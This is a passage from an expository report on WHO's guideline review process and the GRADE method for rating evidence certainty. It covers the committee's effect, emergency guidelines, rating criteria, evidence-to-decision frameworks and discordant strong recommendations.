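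WHO could have measured the GRC's effect more clearly by introducing it in some departments before others, in random order, and comparing the early and late departments. Instead, the requirement applied across the organization, so researchers have to rely partly on what staff remember. Most of the evidence from staff favours the GRC. In 2012, many of the 20 people Sinclair and colleagues interviewed saw it as a major force in enforcing the new standards. Several of the staff Gopinathan and Hoffman interviewed in 2016 said the reforms had transformed WHO's methods, and one described them as "totally different from ten years ago".

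The higher scores also partly reflect the overlap between AGREE II and the GRC's requirements. A guideline scores better on AGREE II if it describes its search, explains its recommendations and declares conflicts of interest, and the GRC requires the same things. Approved guidelines should therefore score better if the committee is doing its job. The result still matters, because WHO had asked for much the same in its 2003 rules and departments had ignored them.

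Some interviewees said the committee had nearly collapsed through mismanagement in late 2010 and 2011, around the time the guidelines in the study came out. One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy". Others had feared the "guideline police" at first but came to see the committee as a valuable resource. Skills were also scarce, and some departments depended on one or two people who understood the new methods.

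### Ways around the GRC

Staff could avoid the committee by presenting their recommendations as something other than a guideline. GRC representatives told Sinclair and colleagues about departments that called a guideline a "policy brief" or "meeting report". The rules forbid this, but they can be enforced only if someone notices. Four years later, a staff member told Gopinathan and Hoffman that people were still tempted to avoid the formal process by wording their advice so that it would not look like a guideline.

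Other advice also went unreviewed, though not through deliberate evasion. Many WHO programmes have scientific and technical advisory groups, which are supposed to deal mainly with strategy. Several interviewees said these groups also made recommendations that should have gone through the formal process. One thought that if WHO were setting up the GRC again, everything should go through it. The advisory groups' recommendations would then be reviewed, but a committee that meets once a month would have much more to read.

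The gap was largest in emergencies. *An evaluation of emergency guidelines issued by the World Health Organization* (Norris, Sawin and colleagues, 2018) covers 175 documents WHO issued on H1N1 influenza in 2009, H7N9 influenza and the coronavirus disease MERS in 2013, and Ebola in 2014–2016. It counts 87 as guidelines, although its figures for the four outbreaks add up to 88. The GRC had approved three of them. Only six referred to a systematic or rapid review of the evidence, and nine reported collecting declarations of interest.

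The AGREE II scores were correspondingly low. Median scores for rigour ranged from 5% for MERS to 13% for H1N1, and the median for editorial independence was zero in all four outbreaks. Clarity of presentation scored much higher, with medians between 78% and 89%. The documents gave health workers clear instructions but seldom explained WHO's reasons for them.

AGREE II was designed for guidelines whose writers have months to work, and Norris and colleagues urge caution in applying it to emergencies. WHO also lacked an established method for emergency guidelines. Its handbook now allows advice needed within hours or days to rest on expert opinion alone if necessary, provided WHO discloses this. If the emergency continues, WHO is supposed to replace that advice with a "rapid advice guideline", which takes one to three months and needs GRC approval for both the plan and the final text.

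Time pressure does not fully excuse the missing information, because it takes little time to name the experts, record their interests or state that a recommendation is based on opinion. Only four of the 52 Ebola guidelines stated that they rested entirely on expert opinion. On average, the Ebola guidelines came out 178 days after WHO first graded the emergency in Sierra Leone. This suggests that a faster form of review would have been possible for some of them, although others may have been written in a hurry to answer questions that arose late in the outbreak.

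Norris belonged to the GRC's secretariat and had prepared the handbook, so she had a professional interest in departments following its rules. But the low numbers of approvals and declarations are counts, so they depend little on the evaluators' opinions.

### Better methods and better advice

All these evaluations measured procedure and reporting, not whether the recommendations were correct. A panel can misjudge the balance of benefits and harms even if it documents its search perfectly, and experienced doctors can give sound advice without a methods section. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge that AGREE II cannot fully assess whether a recommendation is appropriate. GRC approval does not establish that a recommendation is correct either, and approved guidelines have often included strong recommendations based on weak evidence.

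Researchers could test the advice more directly by checking how often large later trials contradicted recommendations from before and after 2007. The comparison would need care, because a panel could make a reasonable decision on the available evidence and still turn out to be wrong. Researchers could also track health in countries that adopted a guideline at different times, although richer or better-run health systems might adopt it sooner. Ingold and colleagues found that WHO does not systematically evaluate how countries carry out its recommendations or whether health improves as a result. Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *WHO guidance for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, warn that "guideline publication alone will not improve outcomes", since countries also have to adapt the advice.

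Better procedures may be worth having even without proof that they improve health, because readers can check a documented decision and challenge a bad one. Some WHO staff also value the procedures as protection. They told Gopinathan and Hoffman that they could point to the GRC's checks on conflicts of interest and methods when companies attacked a recommendation or someone complained about a panel. This helps WHO defend good advice, but it would help equally with bad advice that had followed the correct steps.

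### The handbook under revision

WHO has been adding chapters to the 2014 handbook for years, covering qualitative research, diagnostic tests, decision-making, complex interventions and strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence. A supplement from WHO (2023) sets criteria for which kinds of evidence can inform a recommendation. Several of these additions address problems that staff raised in interviews, particularly how to use studies other than randomized trials.

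WHO is working on a fuller revision of the handbook. The GRC's page lists the second edition with the notice "Handbook update under development 2025". The committee's mandate remains broad. WHO says it covers all guidelines that the agency funds, develops, issues or otherwise supports.

WHO will still need people who know how to apply a new handbook. In 2025 its *Bulletin* published a proposal for an international programme to train and certify guideline developers. According to extracts shared by Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2025), guideline developers around the world lack standardized training leading to certification, and too few people are able to produce guidelines. WHO's departments described a similar skills shortage in 2012.

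## How does GRADE rate the certainty of evidence?

GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately, across all the studies that measured it (Meader, 2014). The reviewers who prepare the evidence for a WHO panel therefore do not give a treatment a single overall grade, and the evidence on it can be strong for one outcome and weak for another.

For example, *Efficacy and Evidence Certainty of High‐Frequency rTMS for Cognitive Impairment* lists certainty ratings for 54 outcomes from earlier reviews of transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain. One review had moderate-certainty evidence on overall cognition, where the only concern was possible bias in the trials. Its evidence on processing speed was of low certainty because the confidence interval was also wide enough to include both benefit and harm. Of the 54 outcomes, one had high-certainty evidence,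 14 moderate, 17 low and 22 very low. Other treatments may have much better evidence.

### Where the rating starts

In WHO's summary of the method, evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating and evidence from non-randomized studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then look for five problems that can lower the rating and three features that can raise it for non-randomized evidence.

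Non-randomized studies start lower because some confounding can remain after adjustment. Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known example. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large body of observational research suggested the therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%. Doctors therefore advised millions of women to take it, but randomized trials then found the opposite.

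Harms that only treated people can suffer are an exception. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Almost nobody suffers these injuries in a given month without the procedure, so the study provided high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

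### Bias in the studies

Flaws in a trial's design tend to make treatments look better than they are. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which trials that were not double-blinded, so that patients or staff could know who was getting the treatment, exaggerated effects by 13%. Trials that randomized patients inadequately exaggerated them by 11%.

How much a flaw matters depends on the outcome. As with bed nets, lack of blinding matters less for deaths than for symptoms that people report. It can still affect deaths indirectly if doctors give one group more of another effective treatment.

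Reviewers first judge the risk of bias in each study and then decide whether the flawed studies matter to the overall result. Guyatt and colleagues recommend lowering the rating in most cases where studies at high risk of bias dominate the pooled estimate. They suggest a cut-off for dominance of 55% or 65% of the statistical weight. In a review of ways to get young children to eat more vegetables, 10 of the 15 trials were at high risk of bias and carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers lowered the rating.

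If the studies at low risk of bias carry enough weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the studies at high risk. A review of steroids for pneumonia found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the trials at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in those at high risk. The reviewers used only the trials at low risk and did not lower the rating. If the results had been similar, they could have kept all the trials without lowering the rating, because flawed trials do not always give biased results.

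The direction of the likely bias also matters. A review of the malaria drug primaquine found no increase in side effects, although doctors in the trials knew who was taking it. Those doctors would have been more inclined to blame symptoms on the drug, which would have made it look worse. The reviewers therefore had no reason to lower the rating.

### Conflicting, indirect and missing studies

Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ more than chance would explain. One common measure is I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences instead of chance. In one of the reviews of magnetic stimulation, I² for overall cognition was about 80%. The certainty of the evidence was rated very low because of very serious inconsistency and suspected bias.

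Before reviewers lower the rating for inconsistent results, they look for an explanation, such as a treatment working better in children than in adults. But if they test enough subgroups, they will find some differences by chance. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) therefore advises them to ask whether they predicted the difference and its direction, whether they tested only a few such predictions, and whether the comparison is within trials or between them. If the difference is credible, each subgroup gets its own evidence summary and rating.

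Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question they are used to answer. A ministry in an area with insecticide-resistant mosquitoes would have to consider how well the old bed net trials apply there, even if every trial was flawless. Trials can also be indirect because they measured a different outcome, such as infections when the ministry wants to know about deaths.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results are not published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the results of 74 antidepressant trials and considered 38 of them positive. Companies and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and only three that were not presented as positive.

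Reviewers usually have no such record to check against, so they look for indirect signs. Small studies should scatter evenly around the pooled estimate. If unfavourable ones seem to be missing, they may have gone unpublished. Statistical tests for uneven scatter need at least ten studies and can give false alarms. Guyatt and colleagues also advise suspicion when all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them. Because the evidence of missing studies is so uncertain, they use only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected", and lower the rating only for the second.

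### Imprecision in an invented example

The fifth reason to lower a rating is imprecision, which depends on how large an effect has to be before it matters. In an invented example, five trials with 3,700 participants test a drug for preventing heart attacks, and reviewers find no other problem with them.

Without the drug, 100 in every 1,000 people have a heart attack within five years. The risk ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.98. Multiplying the baseline risk by each of these figures gives the risk with the drug:

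- Best estimate: 100 × 0.80 = 80 per 1,000, or 20 fewer heart attacks
- Most favourable end of the interval: 100 × 0.65 = 65 per 1,000, or 35 fewer
- Least favourable end: 100 × 0.98 = 98 per 1,000, or 2 fewer

Suppose also that the drug is expensive and unpleasant to take, so preventing fewer than 10 heart attacks per 1,000 people would not be worthwhile. The best estimate of 20 is above this threshold, but the interval, from 2 to 35, includes values below it. The reviewers therefore lower the certainty by one level, from high to moderate.

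They report the result in a summary-of-findings table, which has a row for each important outcome. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) recommends showing both relative and absolute effects in these tables, along with the certainty. The row for heart attacks might look like this:

| Outcome | Participants (trials) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Difference (95% interval) | Certainty |
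|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack within five years | 3,700 (5) | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98) | 100 per 1,000 | 80 per 1,000 | 20 fewer per 1,000 (35 fewer to 2 fewer) | Moderate, lowered one level for imprecision |

The rating depends on the threshold. If preventing any heart attacks were worthwhile, the threshold would be zero, and the interval would not cross it. The same five trials would then provide high-certainty evidence that the drug prevents some heart attacks, though they provide only moderate-certainty evidence that it prevents at least 10 per 1,000. Zero is not always a sensible threshold. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues warn in *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null* that rating certainty in a benefit or harm is misleading when the best estimate is close to no effect.

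The rating also depends on the baseline risk. Among patients with a risk of 600 per 1,000, the same risk ratio would mean 120 fewer heart attacks, with an interval from 210 fewer to 12 fewer. The whole interval would then be above the threshold of 10, so reviewers would have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision. The same trials can therefore provide high-certainty evidence of a worthwhile benefit in one group of patients and moderate-certainty evidence in another.

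### Reasons to raise the rating

Non-randomized evidence can rise above low certainty if the effect is so large that confounding is unlikely to explain it. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering an increase of one level for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for one above 5 or below 0.2. They justify these cut-offs with modelling studies, which found that few confounders would be strong enough to produce such effects. The non-randomized studies must also be free of serious bias and precise enough to rule out a smaller effect.

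A review of observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. An effect this large is enough to raise the rating one level, to moderate. The household surveys of bed nets would not qualify for a higher rating, because 23% fewer deaths is a relative risk of only about 0.77.

The rating can also rise if larger doses have larger effects. This pattern is less convincing when something else increases along with the dose. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy smokers also drank more coffee, and the cause turned out to be smoking.

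The third reason applies when the likely confounding would have hidden an effect that the studies found anyway. If doctors give a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still live longer than other patients, the drug may work better than the studies suggest. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* applies the same reasoning to safety. If studies find little or no harm even though every plausible bias would have exaggerated it, an important harm is unlikely.

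### Starting non-randomized studies at high

Some reviewers assess non-randomized studies with the ROBINS-I tool (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions). In the revised version, they first list the confounders that matter for their question and screen out studies with critical flaws. They then answer three to 11 questions in each of seven areas. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating for each area, from low to critical risk of bias.

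ROBINS-I already counts confounding as a bias. If reviewers used it and also started the evidence at low, they would penalize the studies twice for the same problem. GRADE therefore lets them start at high and lower the rating for any biases they find with the tool. Serious confounding would typically lower the rating by two levels, to low, where the evidence would have started under the usual method. As Guyatt and colleagues note, the two approaches should lead to the same final rating, but reviewers who start at high have to explain what is wrong with the particular studies they are reviewing.

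Using ROBINS-I takes skill and time. Evaluations of the first version found that review teams often used it incorrectly, misunderstood its questions and struggled with unclear instructions. ROBINS-I is meant to replace a crude rule with a careful assessment, but it has little advantage if reviewers cannot apply it properly.

Whether low is a fair starting point is a separate dispute, particularly in public health, where trials are often impossible.

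### What Core GRADE simplified

By the 2020s, GRADE's instructions had become hard to follow. Its developers had published so many papers over 20 years that the guidance was poorly organized and in places out of date, according to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025). Guyatt and colleagues responded with Core GRADE, a basic version set out in seven *BMJ* articles.

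Core GRADE starts non-randomized studies at low certainty and makes ROBINS-I optional, for reviewers who want a more detailed assessment. It classifies each study as having a low or high risk of bias. For trials, it favours a new checklist with six core items, although reviewers have little experience with it yet. Reviewers can raise a rating for only two reasons, a large effect or a dose-response pattern. They may decide not to lower a rating because of the direction of bias, as with primaquine, but they can no longer raise one for that reason.

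A simpler method should be easier to teach, which would help organizations short of trained people, such as WHO. But having only two categories can make very similar studies look different if they fall narrowly on opposite sides of the dividing line. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge this and ask reviewers to keep borderline cases in mind when making later decisions.

### Do reviewers agree on the grade?

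*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) tested whether GRADE makes reviewers more consistent. After two training exercises, participants rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. They agreed with each other more when they used GRADE. The paper concluded that two people working independently could produce reliable ratings, and that having pairs agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability. Because GRADE always came second, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the evidence again.

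A later study, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), found only moderate agreement between reviewers. Thirteen professional reviewers rated 160 sets of evidence, with two people rating each set independently. The agreement coefficient was 0.56 (confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68), where 1 is perfect agreement. Six of the 13 had used GRADE in no more than five reviews, so more experienced reviewers might agree more often. But the reviewers all worked from the same prepared summaries of the trials, which included judgements about bias. Reviewers who had to make those judgements themselves would have more to disagree about.

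Published reviews use different standards for judging a study's risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of stomach drugs that classified a trial as high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw. A review of meat and health required two such flaws, and a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required three. The reviews covered different kinds of studies, which may justify some of the variation, but Guyatt and colleagues consider any threshold above two questionable.

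Such choices can lead to public disputes. In 2024, critics accused a review team of rating its evidence too generously and departing from GRADE's guidelines. Crotty, Gartlehner and Viswanathan (2024) defended the ratings in *Response to commentary by Mattos et al. (2024)*. GRADE gave both sides a common set of rules to argue about.

Fixed rules would make ratings more consistent. Alex Pollock and colleagues wrote an algorithm that lowered the grade according to the number of participants, the risk of bias, the variation between results and the quality of the review. M. Hassan Murad, who later worked on Core GRADE, and several colleagues objected in a letter that rating evidence is necessarily a matter of judgement. Pollock, Brady and colleagues replied in *The purpose of rating quality of evidence differs in an overview*, which distinguished between summarizing many reviews and writing recommendations.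 The heart attack example supports Murad's point for recommendations, since a rule based on the number of participants would ignore the size of benefit that matters to patients, but consistency may matter more to someone comparing hundreds of results.

### Do better grades predict more stable results?

Reviewers can agree on a rating and still be wrong. Nobody knows a treatment's true effect, so researchers cannot check ratings against it. Gartlehner and colleagues instead checked whether estimates with higher grades stayed about the same as new trials came in.

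They found 50 results in 37 Cochrane reviews that the reviews' authors had rated as high certainty, each based on more than eight trials. For each result, they pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six, and gave these partial sets to the reviewers, who did not know the final result. They counted an estimate as stable if its size was similar to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. They used three definitions of "similar".

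In an earlier survey, people who produce or use systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to remain stable, but no more than 33% of those in the lowest category.

| Grade | Sets of evidence | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71% to 76%, depending on the definition |
| Very low | 24 | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

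Moderate ratings matched expectations, but low ratings did so only in part. The team used a C index to measure how well the grades separated stable from unstable estimates. To calculate it, they paired every stable estimate with every unstable one and found the share of pairs in which the stable estimate had the better grade, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50 and a perfect system 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

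The result for high-certainty evidence is less damaging than it looks because it comes from only 17 sets. Meeting the 86% expectation required 15 stable estimates, and 12 or 13 were stable.

The sample also made weak evidence look more reliable than it usually is. Every set came from a question on which the evidence eventually reached high certainty, which was unlikely if trials kept producing conflicting results. The early trials were also part of the final result with which the team compared them, which made large changes less likely. Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low grades were too strict, but they could not estimate from this sample how often weak evidence in general proves wrong.

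The test used a slightly adapted version of GRADE from a US government programme. The researchers were insiders, since two of them belonged to the GRADE Working Group and three had helped write the programme's guidance.

### GRADE's new definition of certainty

GRADE's developers came closest to an answer in 2017, when they published a new definition of certainty. Older definitions described how likely further research was to change an estimate, which is roughly what Gartlehner and colleagues tested. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017), which Gartlehner co-wrote, instead defines it mainly as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold.

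Under this definition, an estimate can change without the rating having been wrong. If new trials of the invented heart drug reduced its benefit from 20 fewer heart attacks to 12, a test of stability might count this as a failure, even though the benefit would still be above the threshold of 10 and the original conclusion would stand. This is a reasonable objection to the stability test, but it does not show that the ratings are accurate. A better test would count how often later trials put the effect on the wrong side of the reviewers' threshold.

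The new definition has spread slowly. Schünemann and Neumann (2022) were still debating its limited uptake five years later, in *The construct of certainty of evidence has not been disseminated*. Some reviews, such as *Virological outcomes of third-line antiretroviral therapy in a global context*, have continued to explain their grades in terms of what further research might change. Readers of those reviews would reasonably expect the stability that Gartlehner and colleagues did not find.

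### What happens when Cochrane updates a review

Djulbegovic and colleagues tested the grades by comparing Cochrane reviews with their later updates. In 207 pairs, the odds of a low or very low rating rising to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds of a moderate or high rating falling to low or very low. No moderate or high rating fell to very low.

This shows that low ratings are less permanent, but not that low-certainty estimates are less accurate. If reviewers lowered a rating for imprecision, more trials could narrow the confidence interval and raise the rating without changing the estimate.

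The comparison of effect sizes in 192 pairs was less favourable to GRADE. On average, estimates changed by about 2% whether the rating had risen or fallen. Because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, the team also measured the size of each change regardless of direction. The typical change was 12% where the rating had risen, 21% where it had fallen and 13% where it had stayed the same. Only 16 ratings had fallen from moderate or high to low or very low, too few to rule out a substantial difference. In 71 pairs the update had added just one trial, which would seldom change an estimate much, but leaving out updates with few new trials did not alter the findings.

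Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that GRADE loses information by combining different problems into one grade. Bias can push an estimate in a particular direction, while imprecision means the true value could be higher or lower. Two outcomes can therefore have the same low rating when one estimate is probably too optimistic and the other is only imprecise. GRADE requires reviewers to give reasons for the rating, and a panel can learn more about what might be wrong from those reasons than from the grade.

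Neither study tested whether GRADE is right to start non-randomized evidence at low certainty. Gartlehner and colleagues used only randomized trials, and few of the Cochrane reviews in the later study included non-randomized studies. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that GRADE might be better at separating trials from observational studies than good trials from bad ones.

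## How does a panel get from evidence to a recommendation?

A panel that knows how certain the evidence is still has to decide what to recommend. This can be hard, as it was with bedaquiline, the first tuberculosis drug in over 40 years to work in a new way. US regulators gave it accelerated approval in December 2012. Patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis badly needed a new drug because their treatment lasted 20 months or more and succeeded in fewer than half of those who started it. But the available data suggested 10 more deaths per 100 patients with bedaquiline than without it, with a confidence interval from 0 to 89 more.

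An evidence-to-decision framework is a structured list of criteria that a panel works through to reach a recommendation. Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues (2016) introduce it in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, using an adapted version of WHO's advice on bedaquiline as an example. A technical team summarizes the research on each criterion and separately lists any "additional considerations", such as routine statistics or assumptions. The panel then records its judgement on each criterion and can add dissenting views or the result of a vote.

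The bedaquiline panel could not agree on whether the benefits outweighed the harms. It voted ten to four that they did, with two members, including the chair, abstaining. The panel made a conditional recommendation, based on very low-certainty evidence, to use the drug in adults whose doctors could not put together an effective combination of existing drugs. It reasoned that only patients with so few options would accept the risk.

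The deciding benefit was that more patients' samples stopped growing tuberculosis bacteria. But the panel had judged that this mattered less to patients than survival, and it asked for research on whether the laboratory result was a valid proxy for successful treatment. Because the panel recorded these judgments, critics can see where its case was weakest.

### Twelve questions about women's groups

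The criteria vary somewhat with the type of decision. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for public health and applies it to women's groups, an example from WHO's advice on pregnancy. The women meet, usually once a month, with a trained facilitator to identify and tackle problems around pregnancy and birth.

| Criterion | Question for the panel | Judgement on women's groups |
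|---|---|---|
| Priority | Is the problem serious, urgent and widespread? | Yes |
| Desirable effects | How large are they? | Moderate, but uncertain |
| Undesirable effects | How large are they? | Trivial |
| Certainty of effects | How certain is the evidence overall? | Low |
| Values | Is it unclear how much people value the outcomes, or do they differ? | No important uncertainty or variability |
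| Balance of effects | Which option does it favour? | Probably the groups |
| Costs | How large are they? | Moderate |
| Certainty of costs | How certain is the evidence? | Low |
| Cost-effectiveness | Which option does it favour? | Probably the groups |
| Equity | What happens to health inequalities? | Equity probably increases |
| Acceptability | Will the people concerned accept it? | Probably |
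| Feasibility | Can it be done? | Probably |

The panel based some of these judgements on research and others on reasoning. Studies had found that the groups reduced newborn deaths most among the poorest and most marginalized families, which supported the judgement on equity. The panel had no research on how much women valued the main outcomes, so it reasoned that the groups very likely increased social support, which women value, and noted that nobody had identified any harms to weigh against the benefits.

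Acceptability is a separate criterion because people can agree about the effects of a policy and still oppose it. Someone may accept that compulsory helmets prevent injuries but object to the loss of personal freedom. Costs and feasibility can also rule out an effective policy, for instance if a country has nobody to train facilitators.

GRADE has no formula for combining the 12 answers. The panel made a conditional recommendation for women's groups in rural areas with poor access to health services, but the guideline did not explain why. Moberg and colleagues had to infer that the panel chose rural areas because the studies had taken place there. An earlier WHO panel had considered the same limit and rejected it because people in cities can also be marginalized and lack access to care. Both positions are defensible, but only the earlier panel's reasons were available to a ministry responsible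 for a large city.

### Antibiotics for healthy animals

Farmers give antibiotics and similar drugs to healthy animals to make them grow faster or to prevent disease. The drugs favour resistant bacteria, which can then spread to people. In 2017 a WHO panel of 13 outside experts made three strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence. It advised farmers to use less of all the drugs important in human medicine, stop using them for growth, and stop using them to prevent disease in healthy animals. It also made a conditional recommendation, based on very low-certainty evidence, against using the most critical drugs even when animals are sick. Vets could make an exception if tests showed that no other drug would work.

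The panel explains its reasoning in *World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on use of medically important antimicrobials*. Two teams conducted systematic reviews, of 93 and 177 studies, and consistently found less resistance after restrictions on using the drugs on farms. Most of the studies were observational, and few came from poorer countries. For ethical and technical reasons, nobody had run a randomized trial of whether using antibiotics on farms exposes people to resistant infections. A panel that insisted on high-certainty evidence might therefore have waited indefinitely while resistance spread.

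The panel gave four reasons for making the first three recommendations strong: a large and consistent body of evidence, signs of a dose-response pattern, large potential benefits for human health, and little evidence of harm from restrictions. The first two reasons concern certainty. Under GRADE, a dose-response pattern can raise the rating of observational evidence, so a panel that found the pattern convincing could have rated the evidence as moderate. The other two explain why a panel might act on weak evidence. If restrictions do little harm and could preserve lifesaving drugs, they may be worthwhile even if nobody knows exactly how well they work.

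That argument depends on the restrictions doing little harm, and the panel had weaker evidence for this. The panel relied on a narrative literature review, which found that unintended effects on animal health, food safety and farm economics were minor and temporary. Narrative reviews lack a systematic review's safeguards against selective choice of studies.

The US Department of Agriculture rejected the guideline in a statement by its acting chief scientist, which called the recommendations "not supported by sound science" and pointed out that WHO had rated the evidence as low or very low quality (USDA, 2017). The statement also accused WHO of confusing disease prevention with growth promotion, and of publishing before the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, had met to update its own rules at WHO's request. A trade group for veterinary drug makers also challenged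 the recommendations, according to CIDRAP's *WHO calls for an end to antibiotic use in healthy animals* (2017).

The objection that the evidence was low-quality is weak, because US policy already opposed using these antibiotics to promote growth, and WHO's panel had given the evidence for that recommendation the same low rating. The US and WHO disagreed about using them to prevent disease. As IFT's *WHO issues new recommendations for animal antibiotic use* explains, US regulators allowed preventive use under a licensed vet's supervision. WHO would allow it only if a vet judged, from recent laboratory tests, that a particular disease was likely to spread.

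USDA had a better point about prevention. Preventing disease benefits the animals in a way that faster growth does not, so the balance of benefits and harms is different. WHO's panel made separate recommendations on the two uses but justified both with the same four reasons. It would have answered the objection better by separately describing what farmers and animals would lose without preventive drugs than by giving a higher certainty rating.

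### Were WHO's strong recommendations justified?

A strong recommendation based on low- or very low-certainty evidence is called discordant. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, counted discordant recommendations in WHO's guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of 116 guidelines, 43 graded both the evidence and the recommendations. Those 43 contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. More than half of the strong recommendations were discordant, with 95 based on low-certainty evidence and 65 on very low-certainty evidence.

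GRADE's developers advise panels to avoid this combination except in five situations:

1. A patient's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment may help.
2. The evidence of benefit is weak, but there is good evidence that the treatment is harmful or very expensive. The panel can strongly recommend against it.
3. Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and good evidence shows that one is safer or cheaper. The panel can strongly recommend that one.
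4. Good evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful. The panel can strongly recommend against the more harmful one.
5. Good evidence shows a modest benefit, but weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophe. The panel can strongly recommend against the treatment.

In each case, most people would make the same choice despite the uncertainty. *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (Alexander, Brito and colleagues) checked whether the 160 discordant recommendations fitted any of the five cases.

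| Reviewers' judgement | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted one of the five situations | 25 | 16% |
| Evidence deserved a moderate or high rating | 33 | 21% |
| Was really a good practice statement | 29 | 18% |
| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

Ingold and colleagues cite this study as finding that 84.4% of discordant recommendations failed to meet GRADE's criteria. The figure is correct, but it makes WHO's advice look worse than it was. In 62 cases the panel had underrated its evidence or graded something that needed no grade, and the advice may have been sound. The 73 recommendations that should have been conditional are the more serious problem, because they gave ministries the impression that the right choice was clearer than it was.

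The reviewers were applying GRADE's rules, which one of them, Schünemann, had helped develop. Someone who considers the five situations too narrow could reasonably dispute the reviewers' count. For example, the later recommendations on farm antibiotics nearly fit the fifth situation, because losing last-resort drugs could be catastrophic, but the panel lacked good evidence that farmers benefited only modestly from the drugs. A panel might still reasonably decide that the risk to human medicine was too great to wait for that evidence.

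The guidelines in the study also date from the first years after the reform, when many panels were new to GRADE. Alexander later wrote advice for WHO's guideline developers on discordant recommendations.

### Advice that needs no grade

The 29 good practice statements gave advice that hardly anyone would dispute, such as telling doctors to explain a treatment before starting it. No researcher is likely to run a trial in which half the patients get no explanation. If a panel grades such advice by the usual method, the result is a strong recommendation with very low-certainty evidence. This looks alarming, but it means only that nobody has studied such obvious advice. The panel can avoid this by labelling the advice as good practice and leaving it ungraded.

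The "best practice statement" label can also protect advice that deserves more scrutiny. The antibiotics panel issued two such statements alongside its four recommendations. In one, it advised farmers never to start using medically important drugs that are not yet used in food production, including on crops. The panel had no direct evidence, since nobody can study the effects of restricting a drug that farms do not use, so it relied on reviewers' findings about other drugs and on how resistance develops. The advice may well be right, but farmers and drug companies would have to give up future products to follow it, and reasonable people could disagree with it. A graded recommendation would have shown how uncertain the evidence was.

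### Why panels prefer strong recommendations

*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) reports interviews with members of panels that had made discordant recommendations. Some doubted the value of conditional recommendations or feared that countries would ignore them. Others cited political considerations or were highly confident of the benefits even though they had rated the evidence low. The interviewers thought this confidence was only sometimes justified.

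The GRADE specialists who advised the panels were more critical. In interviews for Alexander's doctoral thesis, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), they blamed panel members' lack of commitment to conditional recommendations, resistance to GRADE's rules, and financial and other conflicts of interest. The specialists wanted a clearer role as co-chairs of the panels. They may have been right about some members, but they also had a professional stake in the rules.

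Ingold and colleagues found similar pressures when they studied an HIV testing guideline. Participants who had experience of other WHO guidelines said staff were sometimes reluctant to make conditional recommendations because countries might not adopt them and donors might not pay for them. If this is true, a panel that honestly labels its advice conditional may deprive patients of a treatment it believes in. But when panels call recommendations "strong" to attract money, health ministries can't tell which ones WHO is sure of.

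The 2016 study recommends more training and choosing panel members who are committed to GRADE's principles. Training would help members who misunderstand the ratings, but it wouldn't stop donors from reading "conditional" as "optional". A panel chosen for its commitment to GRADE might also be less willing to notice where the method fits badly. The HIV testing panel took a different approach and specified the settings in which its advice on self-testing and on reaching people through their social networks applied. This gave ministries definite advice to act on without overstating the evidence.

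### What the HIV testing panel needed to know

Ingold and colleagues observed 16 meetings during the 2019 update of the HIV testing guideline and interviewed 13 participants. WHO had commissioned four systematic reviews, which focused on whether each approach to testing worked. Two review teams found randomized trials and did not look for other kinds of studies. A third used a continuously updated meta-analysis, and the fourth used non-randomized studies after finding no trials.

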